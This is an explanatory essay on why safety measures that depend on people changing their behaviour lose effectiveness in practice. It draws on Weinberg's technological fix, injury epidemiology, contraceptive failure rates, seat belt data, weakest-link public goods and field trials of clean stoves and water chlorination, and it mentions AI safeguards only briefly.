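# Why technical safety measures fall short when they need developers and users to change their behaviour

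## Engineering fixes and behavioural interventions

Safety measures differ in how much they depend on the behaviour of the people they protect. An airbag works for everybody sitting in front of it, while a seat belt works only on the trips when people fasten it. Doctors, road engineers and computer security specialists have often found that measures of the seat-belt kind work much less well in ordinary life than in tests. Companies that build artificial intelligence now face the same problem. They can design a chatbot to withhold certain dangerous answers, or they can put a notice under the chat window asking people to check what they read, which does nothing for those who never check.

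An engineering fix protects people by changing a product or an environment, without requiring them to act differently. A behaviour-dependent measure is a technology that protects people only if they use it correctly. A behavioural intervention tries to change what people do by teaching, warning, reminding, paying or punishing them. A seat belt is a behaviour-dependent measure, and a television advertisement urging drivers to wear one is a behavioural intervention. The distinction matters because a seat belt can work well even if the advertisement persuades nobody to wear it.

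### Weinberg's technological fix

Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who helped to design the first nuclear reactors and later directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, made the best-known case for engineering fixes in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966). He argued that a social problem exists because many people individually behave in ways that society cannot accept. The usual remedies, which he called "social engineering", are laws, moral appeals, education and organisation, and they all try to change what people want to do. He thought they work slowly because they need a great many people to give up something now for a later benefit. An engineering project, in his view, needs far fewer decisions. Once President Roosevelt had decided to pursue atomic energy, setting up the Manhattan Project was simple by comparison.

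Weinberg asked whether engineers could turn some social problems into technical ones. A technological fix, in his sense, either removes a social problem without changing people's attitudes or alters the problem to make it easier to solve.

Weinberg's best example makes a problem easier to solve but does not remove it. A woman on the contraceptive pill has to stay motivated every day, and a lapse can undo a month of care. The intrauterine device (IUD), which a clinician inserts once, requires only one decision. Weinberg admitted that women still have to accept the IUD, and that it would solve only part of the problem where a man's standing depended on how many children he had.

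Water shortage was another of Weinberg's examples. One can persuade Californians to use less water, or one can use nuclear power to desalinate seawater cheaply enough that nobody needs to change their habits. Weinberg expected huge desalting plants on dry coasts within ten to twenty years. *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (Johnston, 2018) records that he later expanded the idea into a scheme for nuclear stations to supply whole regions with water, fertiliser and power, which President Johnson's administration did not pursue.

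The idea was already in circulation before it had a name. In the early 1920s Howard Scott, who led a movement to apply engineering principles to all of society, liked to tell a story about passengers who fell from the crowded running boards of streetcars. As Johnston (2018) retells it in *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All*, laws, policing and public education had not stopped the injuries, and engineers then built cars that had no platforms to fall from.

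Weinberg conceded more than his later reputation suggests. He called technological solutions "incomplete and metastable" and accepted almost all of the social engineers' objections, including that fixes are temporary, create new problems as they solve old ones, and require social action to take effect. His gravest example was the hydrogen bomb, which he credited with discouraging large wars by making them suicidal. He accepted that the resulting peace was fragile and that the gap between rich and poor nations would still have to close. He thought technology mostly gives society more time to solve its problems.

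### The critics and the replies

Johnston's research in Weinberg's papers shows how loosely Weinberg could apply the idea. In August 1965, two days after the riots in the Watts district of Los Angeles ended, Weinberg wrote to a science adviser of President Johnson proposing that the government air-condition the slums, because riots seemed to come in hot weather. Four days later he wrote to the head of the riot inquiry and put the cost at about $40 million for some 150,000 dwellings. He admitted that the approach was superficial and "possibly heartless", but hoped it would leave time for deeper change. Air conditioning would not have addressed the harsh police treatment of a Black motorist that set off the riots, or the district's long-standing grievances about racism and poverty.

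"Technological fix" soon became an insult, as did "solutionism", a word that the writer Evgeny Morozov popularised for the urge to solve complex social problems with simple technology, as *Where Technology Leads, the Problems Follow* recounts. Sætra and Selinger (2024), in *Technological Remedies for Social Problems*, complain that critics never properly defined either term, and *The Technological Fix Criticisms and the Agricultural Biotechnology Debate* describes the "technological fix" label as often just a rhetorical tactic. Some of the objections behind the label are still serious.

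A fix can move a harm from one place to another. *The social nature of technology fixes* (Hight and Norbisrath, 2021) describes a copper smelter in Montana whose fumes poisoned cattle with arsenic. In 1923 the Anaconda company installed a device that strips particles from smoke, which cut arsenic emissions to about a third. The company then sold captured arsenic to insecticide makers, and some of it ended up on farmland elsewhere. By some estimates, about 25 tons a day still went into the air. When the plant closed in 1981, more than 250,000 cubic yards of arsenic dust lay on the site, and in 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency moved out all the residents of nearby Mill Creek. The device worked as designed, but there was no plan for the arsenic.

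Philosophers and sociologists have worried more about who gets to define the problem. The philosopher Arne Naess argued from the early 1970s that an engineering solution looks reasonable largely because the problem has been framed narrowly, usually in a way that leaves current habits and interests alone. The sociologists Eugene Burns and Kenneth Studer accepted safer cars and polio vaccine as sensible fixes because they served values people already held, but denied that poverty was nearly as tractable. Fixes also tend to pass decisions from the public to experts. Johnston points out that the IUD requires less of a woman than the pill does, but always involves a medical authority. Weinberg recognised some of this danger and proposed setting up rival expert institutes to check each other's work, which might catch the experts' mistakes but would still leave the public out.

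Weinberg replied that social fixes also have unforeseen side effects, and that because they go to the heart of a problem, they have historically gone "more awry" than technical ones. He gave examples, including Marxism, but did not count the successes and failures of either kind of fix.

Injury researchers Baker and Haddon (1974) argued in *Reducing Injuries and Their Results* that the best place to intervene need not be the main cause of a harm. Psychology and culture may well set off many car crashes, but a good guardrail protects drunk, novice and suicidal drivers, as well as careful drivers who hit ice. On this view, missing the root cause is not in itself an objection to a fix. A critic would have to show that addressing the root cause would save more people for the same money, and Baker and Haddon noted that attempts to change behaviour on the roads had commonly failed.

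In 2008 Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson proposed three rules for when to expect a technological fix to work, which Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* summarises. They developed the rules by comparing vaccines with the teaching of reading. A vaccine contains nearly everything that connects the problem to the solution, so even a badly run health system can deliver it with great success. People can largely agree on whether it works, and researchers have a standard technical core to improve. The teaching of reading has no comparable core, and Sarewitz and Nelson saw no compelling evidence that its methods had become more effective over a century. They concluded that better results are much harder to get where knowledge has to reach people through training, incentives or reorganisation. By these rules, a guardrail is a promising fix, while installing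 air conditioning to prevent riots is a poor one.

### From removing hazards to teaching people

In the early 1960s William Haddon, a physician who helped lead the New York State Health Department and later the US road safety agency, began to call a measure "active" if it required much action from individuals and "passive" if it required none. Purifying the public water supply is passive protection, and requiring households to boil their own water is active. In *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy* (1980), Haddon placed all public health measures on a scale between these two extremes. He wrote that health agencies had consistently found that measures needing the "continued, active cooperation" of the public did much worse than measures that did not. The word "continued" matters because polio vaccination requires cooperation on only a few occasions, whereas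 the older precaution of keeping children away from swimming pools required it in every epidemic.

The scale has at least six recognisable steps:

| Step | Example | What people must do | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | Streetcars without open platforms | Nothing | Johnston |
| Protect automatically | Electrical insulation and fuses | Nothing | Haddon |
| Make safety the default | Organ donation schemes that include drivers unless they opt out | Nothing, unless they object | Hight and Norbisrath |
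| Block the unsafe act | A car that will not start until those in front have dealt with their belts | Take the safe step, or defeat the lock | Baker and Haddon |
| Remind | A buzzer and light for an unfastened belt | Notice and act, every time | Baker and Haddon |
| Teach | Campaigns for careful driving | Learn, remember and act, every time | Weinberg |

A default is what happens if nobody makes a choice. Organ donation does not protect the donor, but it clearly shows how strongly defaults affect behaviour. Participation is fairly low in European countries that ask drivers to opt in and extremely high in those that ask them to opt out. These figures count people who have not objected, not organs transplanted. An interlock blocks an action until somebody has taken a safety step. Its place on the scale is open to argument, since it leaves less to choice than a default does but requires an act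 every time, which gives people a motive to disable it.

Workplace safety specialists rank measures in much the same order. *Hierarchy of Controls*, from NIOSH, the US government's research institute for workplace safety, sets out five levels. Employers should first try to eliminate the hazard, then substitute something safer, such as plant-based printing ink for solvent-based ink, and then install engineering controls such as ventilation and barriers. Administrative controls, such as training and job rotation, come next, and personal protective equipment, such as respirators and gloves, comes last. The first three rank highest because they reduce exposure "without significant human interaction", whereas training and protective equipment need steady effort from workers and their supervisors. San José State University's safety guidance lists interlocks as engineering controls, alongside machine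 guards and guardrails.

The scale and the hierarchy match only loosely. The hierarchy has no level for defaults, and it ranks measures by their general effectiveness, so the order may not hold in a particular workplace. NIOSH says the best engineering controls stop users from interfering with them and do not make the work harder, so it clearly expects people to tamper with clumsy ones. Elimination and substitution are often the hardest measures to bring into an existing process, but they may be the cheapest if designers consider them at the start. Measures from different levels can also be combined. After the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the US aviation regulator required changes to both the aircraft and pilot training. Human Factors 101's *Should you focus on behaviours?* contrasts this example with safety programmes that concentrate on "fixing the worker".

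### Whose behaviour has to change

Whether a measure is passive depends on the group in question. One that needs no action from drivers may still need a great deal of work from a carmaker. Three groups are involved. End users are the people who drive the car, drink the water or type into the chatbot. Individual developers are the engineers and programmers who choose the tools and materials and build the product. Organisations are the companies, regulators and public bodies that decide what to build, fund, sell or forbid.

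An engineering fix for one group usually requires another group to make a decision, and often to take on a lasting duty. Clean tap water is the plainest example. Households only have to turn on a tap because a city has paid for a treatment plant and for staff who run it every day. Johnston (2020), in *The Future for Fixing*, lists expert implementation and acceptance by citizens among the typical features of a technological fix, and cites American bridges from the 1930s that have failed for lack of monitoring and maintenance.

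Moving the burden in this way helps because, as Weinberg argued, fewer people have to decide. A regulator can also watch a handful of carmakers more easily than millions of drivers. But a few unwilling organisations can then delay protection for everybody. Haddon valued the active-passive distinction partly because it "forces an examination of who should do what", and he had a current dispute in mind. By 1980 the US government had been in conflict for more than twelve years over whether to make carmakers provide automatic crash protection, and the companies that opposed the rules argued that responsibility lay with the individual.

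Safety systems sometimes depend on people whom the designers barely considered. In October 1992 the London Ambulance Service switched to a new computer system for dispatching ambulances, which was meant to shorten response times. Hight and Norbisrath explain that it worked properly only if control-room staff and ambulance crews entered almost perfect information the first time, under stress. Errors set off alarms that crowded the operators' screens, and some operators reported that emergency calls scrolled out of sight. Dispatch times reached three hours, and at least 20 people may have died as a result. A later project succeeded after a new director of computing consulted the staff from the beginning and tested prototypes with them. Hight and Norbisrath conclude that the trouble was fundamentally social. That oversimplifies a little, since software that lets an emergency call scroll off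 the screen is badly engineered, but the designers had indeed neglected what their system would require of its operators.

### Efficacy, effectiveness, uptake and adherence

Efficacy is how well a measure works when people use it as intended, as in a laboratory or a closely supervised trial. Effectiveness is how well it works in ordinary life. Uptake is the share of the people concerned who start using it, and adherence is how consistently and correctly they use it after that. Older authors use these terms less strictly. When Haddon called passive measures more "efficacious", he was describing what health agencies saw in practice, which is effectiveness.

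The ketogenic diet shows why a single number is not enough. It is high in fat and very low in sugar and starch, and it can reduce seizures in children whose epilepsy does not respond to drugs. According to Hight and Norbisrath, most parents reject it. They quote a 2007 account by Freeman and colleagues, which reports that 40 to 50 per cent of the children who start the diet give up within six months because it is too difficult or does not help enough. After a year, 10 to 15 per cent have no seizures, and 30 per cent have cut them by more than 90 per cent. These results include the children who gave up, so they understate the benefit for those who stay on the diet, some of whom stay because it is working. They also overstate the benefit across all the children whose parents could have tried it.

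Weinberg's contraceptives, the pill and the IUD, both depend on uptake, but the pill also depends on daily adherence, so missed doses can reduce its protection. An engineering fix needs neither uptake nor adherence from the end user, which is why its effectiveness tends to stay closer to its efficacy. It still needs both from the organisation that installs it. A factory has to decide to buy the ventilation system, and afterwards somebody has to keep it switched on and change the filters.

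## How protection is lost between the laboratory and everyday use

A safety measure with high efficacy can still prevent little harm, because people have to obtain it, start using it, use it properly and keep using it. Some people drop out at each step, and the losses multiply:

protection achieved = efficacy × reach × use × correct use × continued use

Reach is the share of the people at risk who can get the measure. Use is the share of those people who start using it. Correct use is the share of starters who use it properly, and continued use is the share of correct users who still do so when the danger comes. Reach and use make up uptake, while correct use and continued use make up adherence. Because each share counts only the people who completed the step before, multiplying the four gives the fraction of the possible harm that the measure prevents.

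In a hypothetical example, a device prevents 90 per cent of injuries in the laboratory, and 80 per cent of households can get it. Of those households, 60 per cent start using it, 70 per cent of those that start use it correctly, and half of the correct users keep using it. The device then prevents about 15 per cent of all injuries (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5).

| Step | Invented value | Protection left after this step | Final protection if only this step were perfect |
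|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.17 |
| Reach | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Use | 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Correct use | 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Continued use | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

Perfecting the technology would raise the final figure only from 0.15 to 0.17, while making the last three steps automatic would raise it to 0.72. Raising any step to 1 divides the result by that step's old value, so the step with the lowest value offers the largest gain. A less effective device can even be the better choice if it is automatic. In this example, one with an efficacy of 0.5 would prevent 40 per cent of injuries, more than two and a half times as many as the more effective device that depends on its users.

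Improving one factor in the formula can also lower another. A committee of the US National Academies studied devices that press drivers to fasten their seat belts, and found that drivers generally accept a device less readily the more it intrudes on them. The committee warned that if drivers disable a device or refuse to buy it, its effectiveness may fall to zero, whatever its potential.

The formula makes three other simplifications. It treats each step as all or nothing, so somebody who uses a measure badly is counted as getting no protection, although imperfectly used contraceptives still give some. It assumes that the people who drop out face the same danger as those who stay, which is not true of seat belts. It also assumes that one person's protection does not depend on what others do, which is not true of safeguards that several companies have to adopt.

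### Perfect and typical use of contraceptives

Contraception researchers publish two failure rates for each method. The perfect-use rate, which corresponds to efficacy, covers people who follow the instructions every time. The typical-use rate, which corresponds to effectiveness, covers everyone who reports using the method, including those who forget pills or sometimes skip the condom.

*Contraceptive failure in the United States* (Trussell, 2011) estimated the perfect-use and continuation rates below. *Appendix D*, a table for American health workers from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), gives the same figures. The typical-use rates are more recent and come from the CDC's public guide, *Contraception and Birth Control Methods*. The implant is a small rod that releases a hormone for up to three years after a clinician puts it under the skin of the arm.

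| Method | Pregnant within a year, perfect use | Pregnant within a year, typical use | Still using the method after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male condom | 2% | 13% | 43% |
| Pill | 0.3% | 7% | 67% |
| Implant | 0.05% | 0.1% | 84% |

With perfect use, the pill fails about a seventh as often as the condom. With typical use it fails about half as often, because typical use reduces the pill's protection much more than the condom's. A manufacturer who eliminated every failure of the pill itself would prevent only about 0.3 of the 7 pregnancies per 100 users each year. The other 6.7 happen because users miss pills, take them late or run out. The implant requires nothing of its users after the clinic visit, so its failure rates with perfect and typical use are almost the same. Even the small difference in the table comes from combining two sources. Trussell set both of the implant's rates at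 0.05 per cent, somewhat arbitrarily, because 15 clinical studies had recorded no failures.

Typical users of the pill are still well protected. Trussell estimates that 85 per cent of couples would conceive within a year if they gave up contraception, so a failure rate of 7 per cent in typical use means that the pill prevents more than 90 per cent of those pregnancies. A user who misses a pill keeps some protection. Trussell attributes the gap between perfect and typical use to how hard a method is to use perfectly and how forgiving it is of mistakes. For a forgiving measure, the "correct use" term in the formula should be the average share of protection that users keep, because counting only the perfect users would exaggerate the loss.

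Typical-use rates leave out people who have stopped using a method, so the last column of the table shows a further loss. People can stop the pill by not taking it, but a clinician has to remove an implant. The figures include people who switched to another method, so those who gave up condoms or pills were not necessarily left unprotected. For measures without a good substitute, such as clean cooking stoves and chlorine for drinking water, declining use can undo most of the benefit.

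The typical-use rates come from surveys, and Trussell called "use" a very elastic word in these rates. A woman counts as a pill user if she considers herself one, even if her supplies ran out months ago. Women also under-report abortions, which makes methods look more effective than they are, and over-report contraceptive use at the time of conception, which makes methods look less effective. Trussell thought the under-reporting mattered more and corrected for it. The rates can also change over time. The Guttmacher Institute's *Failure Rates for the Most Common Contraceptive Methods Have Improved* reports that the typical failure rate for condoms in the US fell from 18 per cent in 1995 to 13 per cent in a survey covering 2006 to 2010.

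Better support for users can narrow the gap. Sanders, Carter and colleagues (2026), in *Three-Year Contraceptive Failure Rates During the HER Salt Lake Contraceptive Initiative*, followed 4,275 people in Utah who were counselled about their priorities and given the method they chose on the same day. Those who chose pills went home with three months' supply. For three years, everyone could get refills or change methods free of charge. In the first year, only 1.9 per cent of pill users became pregnant because the method failed, compared with the usual 7 per cent. Condoms did equally well, but that result is based on 52 users and one pregnancy.

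The study also narrowed the implant's lead by finding a higher failure rate for the implant itself. One per cent of implant users became pregnant in the first year, about ten times the published rate. The researchers searched birth certificates and medical records for pregnancies that participants did not report, and suggest that earlier studies missed some. Across all the methods, long-acting ones failed in 1.0 per cent of users and shorter-acting ones in 1.6 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. An earlier American project, which also made contraception free but steered people towards long-acting methods, found a twentyfold difference.

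Free refills and counselling seem to have done less for continued use. After three years, 35 per cent of pill users were still on the pill and 55 per cent of implant users still had the implant. The participants also knew researchers were following them, and nearly a fifth dropped out before the end. Sanders and colleagues say their result may be a "best-case scenario". It still suggests that much of the usual gap comes from clinic visits, costs and refills, which health services can change, and not only from users forgetting.

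### When the people without protection are most at risk

Each June, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) observes traffic at about 1,600 randomly chosen places. According to NHTSA's *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026), 91.2 per cent of the drivers and front-seat passengers observed in 2024 wore a belt. But 39.7 per cent of the front-seat occupants killed in daytime crashes that year were not wearing one.

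Comparing these two numbers shows how much more dangerous it was to travel unbelted. Among the dead there were 39.7 unbelted people for every 60.3 belted ones, a ratio of 0.658. On the road there were 8.8 unbelted people for every 91.2 belted ones, a ratio of 0.0965. Dividing the first ratio by the second shows that, for the same time on the road, an unbelted person was about 6.8 times as likely to die as a belted one.

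The belt itself explains only part of this. NHTSA estimates that belts cut the risk of death by 45 per cent in passenger cars, so going without one multiplies the risk in the same crash by 1 ÷ 0.55, or 1.8. In light trucks (pickups, vans and sport utility vehicles), belts cut the risk by 60 per cent, so the multiplier is 1 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5. Dividing 6.8 by these multipliers leaves a factor of about 3.8 or 2.7. American roads carry both kinds of vehicle, so the true figure probably lies in between. Unbelted people therefore seem to get into potentially deadly crashes roughly three times as often as belted people.

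If unbelted people had crashed as often as everybody else, they would have made up about 15 per cent of the deaths, or 19 per cent using the light-truck figure. Their actual share was about 40 per cent.

Death records imply that seat belts prevent about a third of daytime deaths, less than the 41 per cent obtained by multiplying the belt's efficacy in cars by the share of people who use it (0.45 × 0.912). About 60 of every 100 people who died wore belts. If belts save 45 of every 100 wearers who would otherwise die, those 60 deaths imply that about 110 belted people were in crashes that would have killed them without a belt. Adding the 40 unbelted people gives 150, of whom belts saved 50. The "use" term in the formula should therefore measure how much of the danger a measure covers, which can be much less than the share of people who have adopted it.

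NHTSA's own analysts make the same kind of correction. *Belt Use Regression Model* (Wang and Blincoe, 2003) divides the number of deaths among belted people by one minus the belt's effectiveness to estimate how many would have died without belts. In 2001, observers saw 75 per cent of front-seat occupants wearing belts, but the paper estimates that only 57 per cent of people in potentially fatal crashes wore them. Some of the difference arises because the second figure also covers back seats and night-time travel, where belt use is lower.

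The extra risk seems to come largely from how unbelted people drive. Pickrell (2013), in *Analysis of Passenger Vehicle Driver Restraint Use in Fatal Crashes*, studied nearly 395,000 drivers in fatal crashes from 2001 to 2010. Drivers with very high blood alcohol had about four times the odds of being unbelted compared with sober drivers. Speeding doubled the odds, and driving without a valid licence raised them by about 60 per cent. Place and vehicle may matter too, since NHTSA's observers saw lower belt use in pickups, in rural areas and on roads with light traffic.

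The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- Observers count belts in June, just after a national enforcement campaign, whereas the deaths cover the whole year. If belt use is lower in other months, the factor of 6.8 is too high.
- The survey has a margin of error. Its range for belt use, 89.0 to 92.9 per cent, would put the factor anywhere from 5.3 to 8.6.
- The belt's effect has to be the same for people who usually wear one and people who do not, although the second group may have more violent crashes, in which a belt might help less.
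- The records of who wore a belt have to be right. Kahane (2018), in *A Preliminary Comparison of Seat Belt Use Coded in Crash Databases*, compared them with the devices in cars that log whether the belt was fastened. He found that official records overstated belt use, especially among drivers with little or no injury, who often had to be taken at their word. NHTSA had already lowered its estimates of the belt's effect to allow for this. Any unbelted people among the dead whom the police recorded as belted would make the true factor larger than 6.8.

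None of these is likely to remove the effect completely. Even with the lowest belt use in the survey's range and the larger estimate of the belt's effect, unbelted people would get into potentially deadly crashes about twice as often as belted people.

As seat belt use has spread, the remaining problem has become concentrated in a smaller group of people. Between 2012 and 2024 the unbelted share of front-seat occupants on the road fell from 13.9 to 8.8 per cent, but their share of daytime deaths fell only from 41.0 to 39.7 per cent. NHTSA redesigned its survey in 2024, so its figures for the two years are not perfectly comparable. The National Academies committee had expected something similar when a quarter of Americans still travelled unbelted, noting that each extra percentage point of belt use saves more lives than the last because the remaining non-users crash more. They are also harder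 to persuade. Belt use had risen largely because of laws and well-publicised enforcement, and the few drivers who still rarely or never buckled up tended to object to belts on principle or find them uncomfortable.

However, people without protection do not always face the greatest danger. Among married American couples who do not want a child but avoid contraception, Trussell found evidence that only about 40 per cent conceive within a year. He expected 85 per cent of current users to conceive within a year if they stopped. Many of the non-users probably know that they are unlikely to conceive. Non-users may therefore gain less from contraception than average, in which case the simple formula would understate what it achieves.

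### When protection depends on other people

A seat belt protects mainly its wearer, but some safety measures protect everyone in a group, whoever contributed to them. Economists call such benefits public goods, and they used to assume that the amount of a public good was the sum of the members' contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, analysed two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the group gets only as much protection as its least careful member provides. For example, if several landowners each build a section of a sea wall, the water comes in at the lowest section. Under the best-shot rule, the total equals the largest single contribution, as when several laboratories look for a vaccine and one success is enough.

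Safety measures can be additive, threshold or weakest-link, depending on how their benefit changes with adoption. Each new adopter of an additive measure brings some extra benefit. A threshold measure does little until enough people adopt it, after which further adopters add little. One non-adopter can largely undo a weakest-link measure, however many others adopt it.

Vaccination against an infection that spreads from person to person is partly a threshold measure. If each case would infect four others in a population with no immunity, outbreaks die out once more than three-quarters of people are immune. If the vaccine works in 90 per cent of recipients, a health service has to vaccinate about 83 per cent of the population to reach that level. The measure is also partly additive, because every vaccination protects the person who receives it.

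The same level of adoption can produce very different results. Suppose that ten invented companies of equal size sell a poisonous cleaning chemical, and nine of them adopt a safeguard. The result depends on the kind of safeguard:

| Safeguard | Type | Benefit when nine of ten suppliers adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| Caps that small children cannot open | Additive | About 90 per cent of the full benefit |
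| A scheme to collect leftover chemical, which a waste firm will run only if eight suppliers join | Threshold | Nearly all of it, though seven suppliers would have achieved nothing |
| Refusing to sell to anyone who wants to poison people | Weakest-link | Perhaps none, since a poisoner can buy from the tenth supplier |

Suppose ten suppliers each have a tenth of the market, and nine of them adopt a safeguard. If the safeguard is a child-resistant cap, it prevents about nine-tenths of the accidents, because small children do not look for the one bottle with an ordinary cap. If the safeguard is questioning people who buy poison, the tenth supplier may get all the dangerous customers, because poisoners look for a seller that asks no questions. A count of adopters would show 90 per cent uptake in both cases.

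Few real cases are so extreme. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) treats Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule as one end of a range, with many "weaker-link" cases where the lowest contribution matters most but the others still count. Some poisoners will not find the tenth supplier, will not want to pay more, or will give up after the first refusal. If three in ten are stopped in one of these ways, the nine careful companies have prevented 30 per cent of the poisonings, rather than 90 per cent or none. The value of such a safeguard therefore depends on how hard it is to find and use the one supplier that lacks it. Similarly, how much AI developers gain by building safeguards into their own models depends on how hard it is to find and use other companies' open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter.

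Hirshleifer argued that groups fall less far short of the protection they want under the weakest-link rule than under the usual summing rule. A member who contributes less under the summing rule can rely on others to make up for it, but under the weakest-link rule nobody can, so cutting back reduces everybody's protection, including the member's own. He thought this helps to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters. Experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) supported his argument, with people relying on others' contributions least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule.

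The argument works only if every member wants the protection enough to pay for its share. The landowner with the lowest section of the sea wall will be flooded too, but the tenth chemical company may profit from the customers the others turn away and suffer little from the poisonings. Its power to undo everyone else's efforts then makes the problem worse, and the nine careful companies have less reason to keep paying for checks that a poisoner can avoid by going elsewhere. A voluntary scheme for child-resistant caps can do a lot of good by signing up the willing suppliers first, but a scheme against poisoners has to persuade the most reluctant supplier to join, unless somebody compels it.

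## Clean stoves and water treatment: why use fades

Researchers see the use of a safety measure fade only if they keep visiting long after a project has handed out its product. Economists tracked the use of cooking stoves in eastern India for four years, and engineers and health researchers tracked the use of chlorine for drinking water in Bangladesh for ten months. Both products had passed their technical tests, and the households paid almost nothing for them.

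Smoke from cooking is among the world's largest environmental causes of death. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that 2.1 billion people cook over open fires or on inefficient stoves that burn wood, dung, crop waste, coal or kerosene. Fine particles in the smoke go deep into the lungs and enter the bloodstream. WHO attributes 2.9 million deaths in 2021 to household smoke, more than 309,000 of them among children under five. State of Global Air, which tracks the harm from air pollution worldwide, estimates 2.8 million deaths for 2023.

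In 2010 Hillary Clinton announced an international alliance that aimed to put clean stoves into 100 million homes by 2020. India's government had already subsidised 32 million improved stoves in the 1980s and 1990s, but many lasted less than two years.

### The Orissa stove trial

In *Up in Smoke*, Hanna, Duflo and Greenstone (2016) tested a newer stove design in Orissa, one of India's poorest states. The stove is made mostly of mud, like the traditional kind, but it encloses the fire, holds two pots and has a chimney that carries smoke away from the cook. In laboratory tests it burned less wood and gave off less indoor smoke, but those results depended on careful use. The cook had to set the pots correctly on the openings and cover the second opening when it was empty, and somebody had to mend cracks and clear the chimney regularly.

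Gram Vikas, a well-regarded Indian charity, had raised money to subsidise about 15,000 of these stoves. Public lotteries in 44 villages sorted 2,575 households into three groups. The first group got stoves at the start, the second more than two years later and the third at the end, so the researchers could compare households that had won a stove with similar households still waiting for one. Each stove cost about $12.50. The household paid 75 cents of this and supplied mud and labour. Gram Vikas ran training sessions and paid someone in each village to promote proper use and report broken stoves. About 86 per cent of the first group said they had received some training. Hanna and colleagues consider this a better programme than most charities manage at that price.

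The researchers measured carbon monoxide in people's breath, which rises after they inhale smoke. Before the stoves arrived, 27 per cent of the main cooks had readings that suggested exposure equal to smoking ten cigarettes a day. The table shows how households that won a stove differed from those still waiting.

| Difference between winners and households still waiting | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
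|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had the new stove (percentage points) | +65 | +67 | +44 | +72 |
| Had the new stove in good condition (percentage points) | +36 | +43 | +29 | +43 |
| Meals a week on any clean stove in good condition | +3.5 | +3.6 | +1.8 | +4.0 |
| Carbon monoxide in the main cook's breath (parts per million) | −0.53 | −0.17 | +0.07 | +0.10 |

In the first year, carbon monoxide readings were 7.5 per cent lower than in households still waiting for a stove, a difference that was significant only by a lenient statistical standard. There was no detectable drop in later years, and children's readings never fell significantly in any year.

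Most of the stove's potential was lost because many households did not have one in good condition or did not use it properly. Over the four years, winning the lottery raised the share of households that had the new stove by 62 percentage points, but the share that had one in good condition by only 36. Of those with a good stove, about 60 per cent said they cleaned and used it properly. So only about 22 in every 100 households that won a stove were using it as it was used in the laboratory, and probably fewer, since people tend to overstate their good habits. Most households also kept their old stove. They cooked about 14 meals a week and moved only three or so to a clean stove, although this average combines homes that used the new stove for nearly everything with homes that never lit it.

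Hanna and colleagues found no improvement in lung function, coughs, birthweight or infant deaths. Of 30 health comparisons, three met a lenient standard of statistical significance, about as many as chance would produce, and all three pointed towards worse health. Households burned as much wood as before and spent about half an hour more each year on repairs. Yet 89 per cent of owners said they would recommend the stove, and more than 60 per cent of households believed it saved wood, so a customer satisfaction survey would have made the programme look successful.

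The researchers looked for risk compensation, in which people feel better protected and undo the benefit by taking more risks, but found no sign of it. Hardly any of the cooks smoked, men smoked no more than before, and households did not move their cooking indoors.

Falling use does not explain the whole pattern in the table. Households cooked as many meals on good stoves in the second year as in the first, yet the reduction in carbon monoxide was two-thirds smaller. By the fourth year Gram Vikas had repaired or rebuilt many broken stoves and use was at its highest, but the cooks were still breathing as much smoke as their neighbours. Some of this may be chance, because the margins of error are wide. Each later year's result is compatible with a reduction as large as the first year's, and the difference between the first year and the last two combined falls just short of statistical significance.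 The trial provides convincing evidence that the programme had no detectable lasting benefit, but weaker evidence that there was a real benefit at first, which then faded.

The stove itself may also have been part of the problem. In RESPIRE, an earlier trial in Guatemala, fieldworkers inspected stoves every week and arranged free repairs. Carbon monoxide exposure fell by about 60 per cent in women and 50 per cent in children. Hanna and colleagues estimate that in Orissa, cooking every meal on a clean stove would have cut children's exposure by only about 18 per cent. They attribute the difference to cracked stoves and incorrect use, but the Orissa stove was also cheaper than the Guatemalan one, which cost $100 to $150, and may have worked less well. In Guatemala too, health improved less than air quality. Women's lung function was no better, and doctors did not diagnose significantly fewer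 cases of pneumonia in children.

### Two ways to chlorinate water in Dhaka

Drinking water allows a cleaner test than stoves of how much a safety measure suffers when it relies on its users. Chlorine can be added by machine or by hand, but nobody has a cheap stove that works without the cook's cooperation. Pickering, Crider and colleagues (2015), in *Differences in Field Effectiveness and Adoption between a Novel Automated Chlorination System*, compared the two ways of adding chlorine in low-income housing compounds in Dhaka, Bangladesh, where tenants share a handpump connected to the city's leaky pipes. At the start, three-quarters of the pumps delivered water containing *E. coli*, a sign of faecal contamination.

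The team randomly assigned 20 compounds to three groups. Ten were to get an automatic chlorinator, which uses the suction of each pump stroke to draw liquid chlorine into the water, so tenants fill their containers as usual. Five got free chlorine tablets, a safe storage container for each home and regular deliveries of more tablets. The last five got nothing. In the chlorinator and tablet compounds, a promoter also made five visits during the first four months to each home with a child under five.

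| Household drinking water | Automatic chlorinator | Tablets | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had detectable chlorine, in homes with young children, over the whole trial | 75% | 72% | 6% |
| Had no *E. coli*, in the same homes, first five months | 78% | 83% | 31% |
| Had detectable chlorine, in homes the promoter did not visit, last months of the trial | 75% | 40% | Not measured |

The two methods had similar averages over the ten months, but the tablets' average combines two very different periods. While the promoter was visiting, more than 90 per cent of the homes with tablets had chlorine in their water. When the visits stopped, the share fell to between 40 and 60 per cent and stayed there, although staff kept delivering free tablets. The share in the chlorinator compounds did not fall, and in the second half of the trial homes there were one and a half times as likely to have chlorinated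 water as the tablet homes.

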